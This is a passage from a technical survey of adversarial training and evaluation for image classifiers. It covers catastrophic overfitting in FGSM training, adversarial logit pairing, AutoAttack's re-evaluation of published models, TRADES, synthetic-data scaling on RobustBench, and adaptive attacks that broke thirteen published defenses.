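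Wong and colleagues found that starting FGSM from a random point in the ball could prevent the collapse. They tested the resulting networks with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts. All the training runs in the table used the same speedup techniques.

| Training attack on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Unaltered images | Under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
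| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 minutes |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

They also used formal verification, which doesn't infer robustness from failed attacks, to compute the exact robust accuracy of small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. The network trained with randomly started FGSM scored 96.8% and the PGD-trained one scored 96.7%, so single-step training can produce real robustness.

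The details of the random start matter, however. Tramèr and colleagues' attack also began with a random step, but a smaller and more restricted one. When Wong and colleagues used it to train ten MNIST networks, accuracy under PGD averaged 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. With their own version, the average was 86.2% and the standard deviation less than one point.

"Fast Is Better Than Free" attributed the success of FGSM training with a random start to the variety of its perturbations. Without a random start, FGSM usually moves every pixel value by the full ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes and can remain vulnerable to them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by restricting PGD training to images with every value moved by the full ε. The resulting network reached 50.6% accuracy, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so variety was not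 essential.

They argued that the random start helps by shortening the average change, since a gradient is more accurate over a shorter distance. In the version with a step of 10/255, clipping leaves an average change about as long as an FGSM step of 7/255. With early stopping, plain FGSM with the 7/255 step scored 45.4%, almost matching the 45.6% of the random-start version.

This also explains why random starts stopped working at larger perturbation limits. In their tests, plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6/255 and adding random starts made it work up to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD fell to 0% even with random starts. Wong and colleagues' result at 8/255 held up, but random starts did not prevent the collapse in general.

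With early stopping, the designer runs a short PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch and stops training if accuracy under that attack suddenly drops. The check takes little compute and relies on a stronger attack than the one used in training. But stopping early keeps a network that hasn't finished learning, which is why accuracy on unaltered images was only 71% in the table. At ε = 16/255, training with random starts and early stopping gave 22.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training.

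Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own fix, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. In their tests, it prevented the collapse at perturbation limits up to 32/255, and even when training lasted 200 epochs. It did not fully match ten-step PGD training, and training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM, which removes much of FGSM's speed advantage.

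Training with two PGD steps also collapsed, though only at larger perturbation limits than FGSM training did, so the number of steps the training attack needs depends on the limit. GradAlign prevented the two-step collapse at 16/255.

### The logit pairing loss

Kannan and colleagues started from PGD training and tried to make it work on ImageNet. They added a term for the network's logits, which are its raw scores for each label before it converts them into probabilities. For a batch of m images, adversarial logit pairing (ALP) minimizes

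J + λ · (1/m) Σᵢ D( f(xᵢ), f(x̃ᵢ) )

where J is the ordinary classification loss on both the unaltered images xᵢ and their altered versions x̃ᵢ. The function f gives the logits, D measures the difference between two sets of them, and λ is the weight of the new term. Adversarial training teaches a network to label an altered cat as a cat. The pairing term also pushes it to give the altered picture the same scores as the original, which Kannan and colleagues hoped would lead it to rely on more meaningful features.

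Training on ImageNet took about six days on 53 graphics processors. The training attacks were targeted, and so were those in the evaluation. With changes of up to 16/255 and at most ten attack steps, Kannan and colleagues reported these results for Inception v3:

| Training method | Accuracy under the strongest white-box attack tried |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.7% |
| Single-step training by Kurakin and colleagues | 1.5% |
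| PGD training on mixed batches | 3.9% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 27.9% |

The increase from 3.9% to 27.9% is surprisingly large, because the same term had raised accuracy by only 3.2 points on MNIST and 2.5 points on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

Another of their experiments should also have raised doubts. They trained networks to give similar logits to random pairs of unaltered images, which usually had different labels. The training used no adversarial examples, yet it gave high accuracy under PGD on MNIST and SVHN. They suspected that the pairing worked by making the logits smaller, so they tried penalizing large logits directly. On MNIST this reached 86.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 93.2% for PGD training.

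Smaller logits don't necessarily make a network more robust. Halving all of a network's logits leaves every label the same but reduces the squared difference between two sets of logits to a quarter. The pairing term can therefore fall while every adversarial example remains, although J limits how far this can go. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) makes a similar criticism of logit pairing in general.

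### More attack steps against logit pairing

A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet network that the designers had released. Using the designers' own evaluation code, they found that increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 greatly reduced accuracy. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it until it stopped improving or reached 1,000 steps.

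With random target labels and the original limit of 16/255, the attack made the network predict the target label 98.6% of the time and reduced accuracy to 0.6%. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. An ordinary network also scored roughly 0% at this limit, so the defense gave almost no protection. Unlike most of the attacks on the ICLR defenses, this one needed no new technique.

Accuracy under the attack was 27.3 points below the published 27.9%, but the two figures come from different networks. The designers told Engstrom and colleagues that unreleased models had produced the published results. The released network also had a different architecture, a residual network, for which the paper had claimed 30.2%. The attack is strong evidence against the method, but it wasn't run on the networks behind the original claim.

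To see why the designers' attack had failed, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images along two directions, the sign of the gradient and a random one. Around some images, the ALP network's loss was lower and bumpier than an ordinary network's. Gradient descent could still reach adversarial examples there, but it needed more than the ten steps the original evaluation had allowed.

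They also identified two ways ALP departs from the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues. First, it trains on unaltered images as well as altered ones. This probably matters less than it seems, because J still includes the loss on altered images. If both parts of J were close to zero and the attack had found the true maximum, the network would still be robust.

The second departure is more serious. ALP's training attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. ImageNet has 999 wrong labels for each image. An altered image aimed at one of them may be far from the worst case for the others, so even training against a perfect targeted attack would not guarantee robustness to untargeted attacks. Engstrom and colleagues didn't retrain the network with either departure removed, so their results don't show how much each one contributed to the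 collapse.

Both variants let the network lower its training loss while adversarial examples remained. Measurements before and after the collapse show this directly for single-step training. The evidence for ALP is less direct, because Engstrom and colleagues examined only a finished network and did not track how well its training attack worked over time.

A designer can check for this problem by comparing the network's accuracy under the training attack with its accuracy under a much longer one. For the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of 2017, increasing the attack from seven steps to 20 lowered accuracy by only about four points. After catastrophic overfitting, accuracy was almost 87 points lower under PGD than under FGSM.

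## Forty-nine published models under AutoAttack, and the methods that followed

Tests that Croce and Hein published in 2020 give a broader picture of how often published forms of adversarial training fail than the cases of single-step training and logit pairing do. They ran the same four attacks, with the same settings, on 49 networks from recent papers. For networks that stayed close to PGD training, accuracy under attack was typically about 3 percentage points lower than their designers had reported. For networks trained with a different kind of attack, or with altered labels, it was typically almost 30 points lower.

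### The four attacks

AutoAttack runs its four attacks one after another, each only on the images that have survived the earlier ones. The first two are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The third, FAB, looks for the nearest image that the network gets wrong and succeeds if that image lies within the limit. The fourth, Square Attack, is the random search that needs no gradients, and it makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

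Ordinary PGD requires the user to choose a step size, and the best choice varies from network to network. APGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points, the first after 22 of its 100 steps. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. It does the same if the step size was not halved at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. This lets APGD explore the ball with long steps before refining its best result with shorter ones.

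Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of fixed-step PGD on the 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ limits. With the loss function they designed for AutoAttack, the networks' average accuracy was 50.47% under the best fixed-step version and 48.53% under APGD.

Combining four attacks matters because each fails badly on some networks. In the worst cases, Square Attack left accuracy 70 points higher than the best single attack did, and FAB left it 59 points higher. The worst gap was 89 points for one version of APGD and under 12 for the other, which differs mainly in the loss it maximizes.

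### Cross-entropy and the difference of logits ratio

The version of APGD with the 89-point gap uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Let z be the network's raw scores (logits) for the labels and p the resulting probabilities. The cross-entropy is −log p_y, where y is the correct label. Its gradient with respect to the image is

∇ₓ CE = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓ z_i

Every term in the gradient has a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more certain. Suppose three labels have scores of 5, 3 and 1, and the first label is correct. Its probability is 0.87, so the factors are −0.13 for the correct label and 0.12 and 0.02 for the others. If the designer multiplies all the scores by 100, the network still gives the same label to every image, but the second label's probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the usual number format. The computer stores the probabilities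 as exactly 1, 0 and 0, so every factor is zero and PGD's steps don't change the image.

Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), uses the scores directly:

DLR = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i ) / ( z_(1) − z_(3) )

z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, so the loss is positive only when the network is wrong. In the example, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5. Adding a constant to all the scores also leaves the loss unchanged.

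Without its denominator, DLR becomes a loss that attackers had used for years. This loss avoids the rounding problem in this example, but its value still depends on the scale of the scores. In the tests, attacks using it left accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks using DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss that aims at nine wrong labels in turn, which covers every wrong label on CIFAR-10. In a 2020 paper by Pang and colleagues on replacing the cross-entropy loss, one network without adversarial training had 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under APGD with targeted DLR.

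### Losses by type of training

AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of 48 of the 49 networks. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight. Croce and Hein relied on networks that designers had published, sent them or released code for, and some designers did not reply, so the sample was not random. If designers with weak defenses were less likely to cooperate, the true failure rate was higher than in this sample.

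The table covers the 31 CIFAR-10 networks trained for ℓ∞ limits. Croce and Hein did not group their results, so the groups, ranges and medians are additional arithmetic on their figures. The rule for sorting is what the designers mainly relied on:

- **Close relatives of PGD training.** The designers wanted to improve adversarial training itself, for example with more data, faster attacks or an extra term in the loss. The training attack still looks for changes that most disturb the current network's output, and the labels stay correct.
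- **Changed attack or labels.** The designers gave the training attack a different aim, restricted it, or altered the labels as well as the images.
- **Other ideas.** The defense depends on something else, even if the designers also added adversarial training.

| Group | Networks | Points lost | Median loss | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close relatives of PGD training | 15 | 0.3 to 5.7 | 3.0 | 35% to 60% |
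| Changed attack or labels | 5 | 23.0 to 40.0 | 29.3 | 27% to 37% |
| Other ideas | 11 | 0 to 33.9 | 15.2 | 0% to 53% |

A few placements are debatable. For example, one network counted here as a close relative combines PGD training with a term that keeps the internal values of different classes apart. Moving it to the last group would change each median by less than two points.

The close relatives include the 2017 network from MIT, the randomly started single-step training of Wong and colleagues, and MMA, which trains on each image with its own perturbation limit. MMA lost the most, 5.7 points. Five more CIFAR-10 networks, trained for ℓ2 limits with forms of adversarial training, lost between 0.1 and 3.9 points.

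Almost none of the networks based on other ideas were close to that group's median. Four lost less than 3 points, and five ended with about 1% accuracy or less. Those five include a network trained so that its gradients look like natural images, one that keeps the classes apart in its hidden layers, and ensembles of three small networks trained to differ in their predictions.

### New aims for the training attack

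The five networks with a changed attack or changed labels come from four papers published in 2019 and 2020. Feature scattering, by Zhang and Wang, creates training images without using the labels. It alters a whole batch together to push the network's internal values away from those the unaltered batch produces. Adversarial interpolation, by Zhang and Xu, moves each image towards another one and adjusts its label. Bilateral adversarial training, by Wang and Zhang, changes both image and label using a one-step attack. Sensible adversarial learning, by Kim and Wang, limits how far the training attack can raise the loss.

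| Training method | Unaltered images | Claimed | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (2017) | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.0% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 60.6% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.3% | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 36.5% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 91.5% | 57.2% | 56.6% | 35.9% | 34.2% |
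| Bilateral training, first network | 92.8% | 58.6% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 29.4% |
| Bilateral training, second network | 92.8% | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 26.9% |

The robustness claimed for each of the five networks was 10 to 22 points higher than that claimed for the PGD-trained network. Under AutoAttack, each was 7 to 17 points less robust than the PGD-trained network. The five also kept unusually high accuracy on unaltered images, so they had seemed to avoid most of the loss of accuracy that adversarial training usually causes.

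The accuracies claimed for these five networks are close to their accuracies under APGD with cross-entropy, so the designers' attacks were about as strong. Switching to targeted DLR lowered their accuracy by another 21 to 40 points, compared with half a point for the PGD-trained network. Part of this drop came from targeting each wrong label separately. With the DLR loss, the targeted attack lowered the five networks' accuracy by 7 to 12 points more than the untargeted attack did, compared with less than 2 points more for the PGD-trained network.

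The effect of step size points to the same problem. Fixed-step PGD worked 7 to 10 points better against these five networks with steps of 2ε than with steps of ε/10, but slightly worse against the PGD-trained network. A step of 2ε crosses the whole ball, which makes PGD behave more like a random search. Croce and Hein suspect that the defenses had made the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient steps.

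The changes to training probably explain this. As with logit pairing, a training attack that has a different objective, or stops early, can leave high losses at inputs it never reaches. But these five networks kept an accuracy of 27% to 37%, so the altered forms of training still gave substantial protection.

### Curvature regularization and other exceptions

If training on adversarial examples were the only way to get a claim that lasts, the four durable networks among the "other ideas" should not exist. Two of them come from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who had noticed that adversarial training makes a network's loss much less curved around each image. They wondered whether low curvature would be enough by itself. In *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2019) they trained on ordinary images and added a penalty:

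‖ ∇ₓ L(θ, x + hz, y) − ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y) ‖²

Here z is the sign of the gradient, scaled to unit length, and h is a small distance. The penalty measures how much the gradient changes over a short move in the direction an FGSM attack would take. If the loss is linear there, the gradient doesn't change and the penalty is zero. GradAlign, the remedy for catastrophic overfitting, is similar but penalizes only changes in the gradient's direction.

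AutoAttack lowered the two networks' accuracy from 41.4% to 38.5% and from 36.3% to 33.7%. Both networks are less robust than the PGD-trained network of 2017, but their designers' robustness estimates were about as accurate as those of Mądry and colleagues.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), by Qin and colleagues, reported the only one of the 49 robust accuracies that AutoAttack did not lower. Its training method searches the ball around each training example for the point where the loss differs most from its linear approximation, and penalizes that difference. The paper reported 52.81%, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.84%. Qin and colleagues had tested the network with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack, which took far more computation than AutoAttack.

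These penalties discourage the sharp bends in the loss that mislead gradient attacks, which probably helps explain why the designers' own tests were accurate. But a low curvature penalty doesn't guarantee usable gradients. On a staircase function, the gradient is zero before and after a small move, so the penalty is also zero.

The fourth durable network comes from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019) by Atzmon and colleagues. Its training locates the boundary between labels and moves it away from the images. Its gradients do vanish, so APGD with cross-entropy only lowered its accuracy from 81.30% on unaltered images to 79.67%, while targeted DLR lowered it to 41.16%. The designers had claimed 43.17%, which was nearly accurate despite the masked gradients, so they must have used an attack that avoided the problem.

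Some defenses that used adversarial training also failed. Pang and colleagues combined PGD training with their replacement for cross-entropy and claimed 55.0%, but accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.5%, about what PGD training gives by itself. Croce and Hein tested the three-network ensembles with and without adversarial training, at a limit of 0.02. Accuracy fell from 34.0% to 1.0% for one and from 30.4% to zero for the other. They don't say which is which, but the first has lower accuracy on unaltered images, which suggests that it was adversarially trained.

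AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of a network called k-WTA. Each layer of the network keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the output jumps as the image changes. The designers claimed 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, mostly because of Square Attack, and Croce and colleagues reached 7.4% by giving Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

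For a few networks, a proof limits how far the accuracy measured under attack can be from the true robust accuracy. The most robust of the nine MNIST networks came from a certified method and has 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a proven minimum of 93.32%. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a certified network with 32.64% under AutoAttack and a proven minimum of 32.24%. No future attack within the same limits can lower these figures by more than 0.64 and 0.40 points, respectively. On CIFAR-10, this guarantee comes with low accuracy on unaltered images, only 44.73% of which the certified network classifies correctly.

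### Randomized defenses

Croce and Hein also ran AutoAttack on randomized defenses and reported those results separately. At each step the attack averaged 20 gradients, and Square Attack accepted a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs. Croce and Hein left FAB out of three of the nine tests because it stops at the boundary between two labels, where a little randomness can undo the attack.

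| Defense | Limit | Claimed | AutoAttack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five noisy networks, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 51.5% | 45.6% | 5.9 |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 52.8% | 26.3% | 26.5 |
| ME-Net | 8/255 | 40.8% | 18.2% | 22.6 |
| JEM, ten steps | 8/255 | 47.6% | 9.9% | 37.7 |
| JEM, one step | 8/255 | 41.8% | 8.2% | 33.6 |
| JEM, no steps | 8/255 | 19.8% | 6.4% | 13.4 |
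| JEM, ten steps | 4/255 | 72.6% | 48.0% | 24.6 |
| JEM, one step | 4/255 | 67.1% | 45.5% | 21.6 |
| JEM, no steps | 4/255 | 50.8% | 42.6% | 8.2 |

Seven of the nine claims lost more than 10 points, but all nine come from only three papers, so they are not nine independent cases. ME-Net deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image from the rest. JEM trains a classifier that also models which images are probable, and can nudge an input towards more probable images over several steps before classifying it.

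JEM's claimed accuracy at 8/255 rose from 19.8% to 47.6% with ten such steps. Its accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 6.4% to 9.9%. Croce and Hein didn't have to attack the steps, since adversarial examples built for JEM without them worked almost as well on the other two versions.

ME-Net with adversarial training kept 26.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.0% for the PGD-trained network. Its preprocessing step therefore doesn't seem to have helped, though the comparison is rough because the two networks differ in other ways and Croce and Hein tested ME-Net on only 1,000 images.

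### TRADES

Of the close relatives of PGD training, the most influential is TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They split a network's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to a boundary between labels for an attacker to push them across. PGD training lowers the sum without distinguishing between the parts, while TRADES has a separate term for each:

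min_θ E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max_{δ∈S} KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, p(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives for the image, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ and is zero when they are the same. The training attack searches for the change to the image that makes this divergence largest. β sets the weight given to stability relative to accuracy, and a common choice is 6.

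Suppose a network with two labels gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the unaltered image and 0.6 on the altered one. The first term is −log 0.9 = 0.11, and the divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.4) = 0.226. Multiplied by 6, the divergence adds 1.36, so most of the loss comes from the drop in confidence. Training therefore pushes the boundary further from the image even though the attack has not changed the label.

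TRADES resembles adversarial logit pairing, which also penalizes differences between a network's outputs on the original and perturbed images. But the training attack in TRADES maximizes the same difference that training then reduces. The attack in logit pairing sought a chosen wrong label, so the penalty could miss large differences elsewhere in the perturbation ball.

AutoAttack lowered TRADES's accuracy under attack from a claimed 56.43% to 53.08%. The network is 84.92% accurate on unaltered images, so its natural error is 15.1% and its boundary error is 31.8%, compared with 12.9% and 43.1% for the PGD-trained network of 2017. TRADES is therefore about 2 points less accurate on unaltered images and 9 points more accurate under attack, at a slightly smaller perturbation limit (0.031 instead of 8/255).

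Some of this gain came without a new loss. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter found that PGD-trained networks become less robust on test images late in training, even as their training loss keeps falling. By stopping earlier and using a network twice as wide, they reached 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack with ordinary PGD training.

### Extra data, synthetic data and scale

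The late decline that Rice and colleagues found suggests that robust training needs more images than CIFAR-10's 50,000. Most of the progress since 2019 has come from training on more images. The table gives RobustBench's best known robust accuracy at 8/255. In an architecture name such as WideResNet-70-16, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width relative to a standard network.

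| Year | Designers | WideResNet | Added images | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 28-10 | about 500,000 real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 70-16 | real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 70-16 | 1 million synthetic | 88.54% | 64.20% |
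| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 70-16 | real | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Carmon and colleagues took unlabeled photographs from a larger collection, labeled them with an ordinary classifier, added them to the training set, and trained with the TRADES loss. Some of the labels were wrong, but the model still scored 6 points higher than one trained with TRADES without the extra images.

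The two networks from Gowal and colleagues isolate the effect of data, because they have the same architecture and come from the same paper. The extra images raised accuracy under attack by 8.7 points and accuracy on unaltered images by 5.8. Network size mattered less. A WideResNet-28-10 from the same paper, also trained with extra images, reached 62.76% under attack, only about 3 points below the much larger network.

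Rebuffi and colleagues used generated images and got results close to those from real images. Later work relies mainly on diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, trace the approach from early diffusion models to the improved ones that Wang and colleagues used. RobustBench lists networks trained on these generated images as using no outside data, because the generator also learns from CIFAR-10. The generated images may help because each one gives the training attack another ball to search, and because a network can't memorize millions of images as easily as 50,000.

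The quality of the synthetic images matters more than their number. With a WideResNet-28-10, 100 million images from an older generator gave 63.38% robust accuracy, while 20 million from a better one gave 67.31%.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robust accuracy grows with the size of the network, the number of images and the quality of the synthetic ones. They used the resulting formulas to choose the settings for the network in the last row. They also predict from these formulas that, with current methods, accuracy under attack levels off near 90% even with unlimited computation. This prediction extrapolates well beyond any network trained so far.

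Between 2017 and 2024, the best accuracy under attack rose from 44% to almost 74%, with methods that kept the basic procedure of PGD training. But the best network is still 20 percentage points less accurate under attack than without one.

### The leaderboard in 2026 and its corrections

Bartoldson and colleagues' network ranked first in a copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard from April 2, 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, also ranks it first. Bunzel finds no models published after 2024 on this leaderboard, so either progress has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting their models.

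The 75.28% that Bunzel gives for the most robust model is no longer the best estimate. It belongs to MeanSparse, an operator that someone can add to a finished network. Wherever an internal value is close to its average, MeanSparse replaces it with the average, which removes small variations but also flattens the gradient. Attacks that used BPDA to get around the operator lowered the figure to 73.10%. RobustBench keeps such results in a separate column next to the AutoAttack score, and the largest corrections have a common pattern:

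| Addition | Base network | Base network alone | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, later attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | Wang and colleagues, 2023 (CIFAR-100) | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

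The third row is from RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. In each case the addition seemed to make an adversarially trained network more robust, but a better attack then showed it to be slightly less robust than the network without the addition. The attack that succeeded against the Neural ODE block used adversarial examples built on the base network, which again suggests masked gradients.

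None of these four claims lost more than 10 points, because the adversarially trained network underneath remained robust. Among adversarially trained networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard without such an addition, the largest correction is 0.13 points.

Other attacks have improved on AutoAttack without being designed for a particular defense. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used a program to assemble the set of attacks. The program repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that fool the most additional images per step of computation. They built one set for ℓ∞ limits and one for ℓ2, each using a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, then ran them unchanged on 45 leading models from RobustBench. For 29 of those models, they found a lower accuracy than anyone had before.

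### Entry rules and what they leave out

Croce and colleagues give a reason for each of RobustBench's three restrictions:

- **The gradients must not be zero in general.** Attacks without gradients are weaker, and BPDA needs a stand-in designed for each defense.
- **The network must give the same output every time.** Randomness makes gradients less reliable, and a network that changes its answer between runs needs a different definition of robust accuracy.
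- **There must be no optimization loop when the network runs.** Computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or very expensive.

Designers also have to publish a paper and share the trained network, though not necessarily with the public. RobustBench can temporarily list a network without its weights, and marks it as unverified.

An adversarially trained network meets all three restrictions because its defense is in its weights. Rounding, random resizing and most purification methods violate at least one. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions can bias the leaderboard, but they preferred to leave out defenses they could not evaluate reliably. They say they would relax the rules if someone found a reliable standard test for those defenses.

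The rules therefore help explain why adversarially trained networks fill the leaderboard, but they don't make it easier for those networks to score well. If anything, those networks face the attacks best suited to them. Croce and colleagues note that researchers test new attacks on the 2017 network and TRADES so often that some attacks may be overfitted to those two. On the 2017 CIFAR-10 network, the best and second-best attacks they knew of differed by only 0.03 points.

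The leaderboard would exclude a purification method whether its true accuracy was 80% or zero. To compare such defenses with adversarial training, someone has to design an attack for each one.

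## Inference-time defenses published after 2018

After the 2018 study of the ICLR defenses, designers of inference-time defenses knew about obfuscated gradients. Most began to test their work with adaptive attacks, but their claims still failed at about the same rate.

### Thirteen defenses in 2020

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry broke thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They chose defenses that each illustrated a distinct idea, and when two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. The thirteen are therefore not a random sample, but the attackers reported every defense they had selected, whatever the result. The designers of twelve confirmed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

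Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, counts only three of the thirteen papers as lacking an adaptive attack: those on the sparse Fourier transform, the replacement for cross-entropy, and EMPIR. About two thirds of the papers in the 2018 study lacked one.

Eight of the thirteen are inference-time defenses. The other five (k-WTA, the cross-entropy replacement, error-correcting codes, ensemble diversity and EMPIR) change the network or its training. A dash in the table means the attackers don't restate the claim as a single figure.

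| Defense | Mechanism | Test | Claimed | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-WTA | Keeps only the largest values in each layer | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 13.1%; 50.0% with adversarial training | 0%; 0.16% |
| The Odds Are Odd | Flags images whose scores shift too much under noise | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.4% of attacks detected | none detected |
| Generative classifier | Rates how well each label explains the image | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | – | 0% |
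| Sparse Fourier transform | Compresses and rebuilds the image | MNIST, number of changed pixels | over 75% at 55 pixels | 14.8 pixels usually enough (15 with no defense) |
| Cross-entropy replacement | Trains each class towards a fixed target point | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks trained on different yes-or-no tasks | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
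| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| EMPIR | Takes a vote of low- and full-precision networks | CIFAR-10 | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |
| Temporal dependency | Compares transcripts of part and all of a recording | Speech, size of change | – | 46 levels out of 65,536 (41 with no defense) |
| Mixup inference | Blends the image with others and averages the scores | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
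| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35%; 50% with adversarial training | 15%; 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains one detector per class | CIFAR-10, 8/255, 5% false alarms | 30% and 55%, for two versions | 11% and 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Checks stability under noise and distance from the boundary | CIFAR-10 | – | 0% |

Wherever the claimed figure and the figure under attack are both accuracies or detection rates, the second is more than 10 points lower. Most of the ten defenses whose designers had tried an adaptive attack fell as far as the three whose designers had not, so having tried one made little difference. The attackers needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

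Every version that kept more than 15% accuracy included some form of adversarial training. Mixup inference is the clearest example. Its underlying network was trained with a variant of adversarial training and scored 42.5% without the blending step. The designers' adaptive attack averaged several finished adversarial examples, each from an attack that had failed. The new attack instead averaged gradients at every step and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, about the same as the network's accuracy without blending.

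### A detector that measures stability under noise

The Odds Are Odd assumes that noise disturbs the scores of an adversarial image more than those of an ordinary one. Let y be the label that the classifier gives to image x, i another label, z the scores and η random noise. The detector computes

( z_y(x) − z_i(x) ) − E[ z_y(x + η) − z_i(x + η) ]

For each other label i, the detector takes the predicted label's lead over i and subtracts its average lead over i after adding noise to the image. It rejects the image if the result is above a threshold for any i.

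An example with invented numbers shows why standard attacks fail. Suppose the threshold is 2. An ordinary image has a lead of 5, which noise reduces to 4, so its result is 1 and it passes. PGD keeps raising the loss long after the label has changed, and might produce a lead of 20 that falls to 12 under noise. The result is 8, so the detector rejects the image. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just past the boundary, with a lead of perhaps 0.5. Noise then pushes many copies back across the boundary, so the average lead might be −2 and the result 2.5, which is also above the threshold.

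The designers had tried PGD with gradients averaged over the noise. This makes the wrong label more stable, but the lead on the image without noise is still abnormally large. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry changed the objective instead. They picked an ordinary image x_t from another class and minimized

‖ z(x′) − z(x_t) ‖²

The altered image x′ then has scores like those of an unaltered image. This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the images, or 10% when it used ten sources of noise. When the attackers also averaged this objective over the noise, the detector caught none, a rate below its false-alarm rate on unaltered images. The attackers expected score matching to work less well against an adversarially trained classifier but did not test that combination.

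### ME-Net with adversarial training

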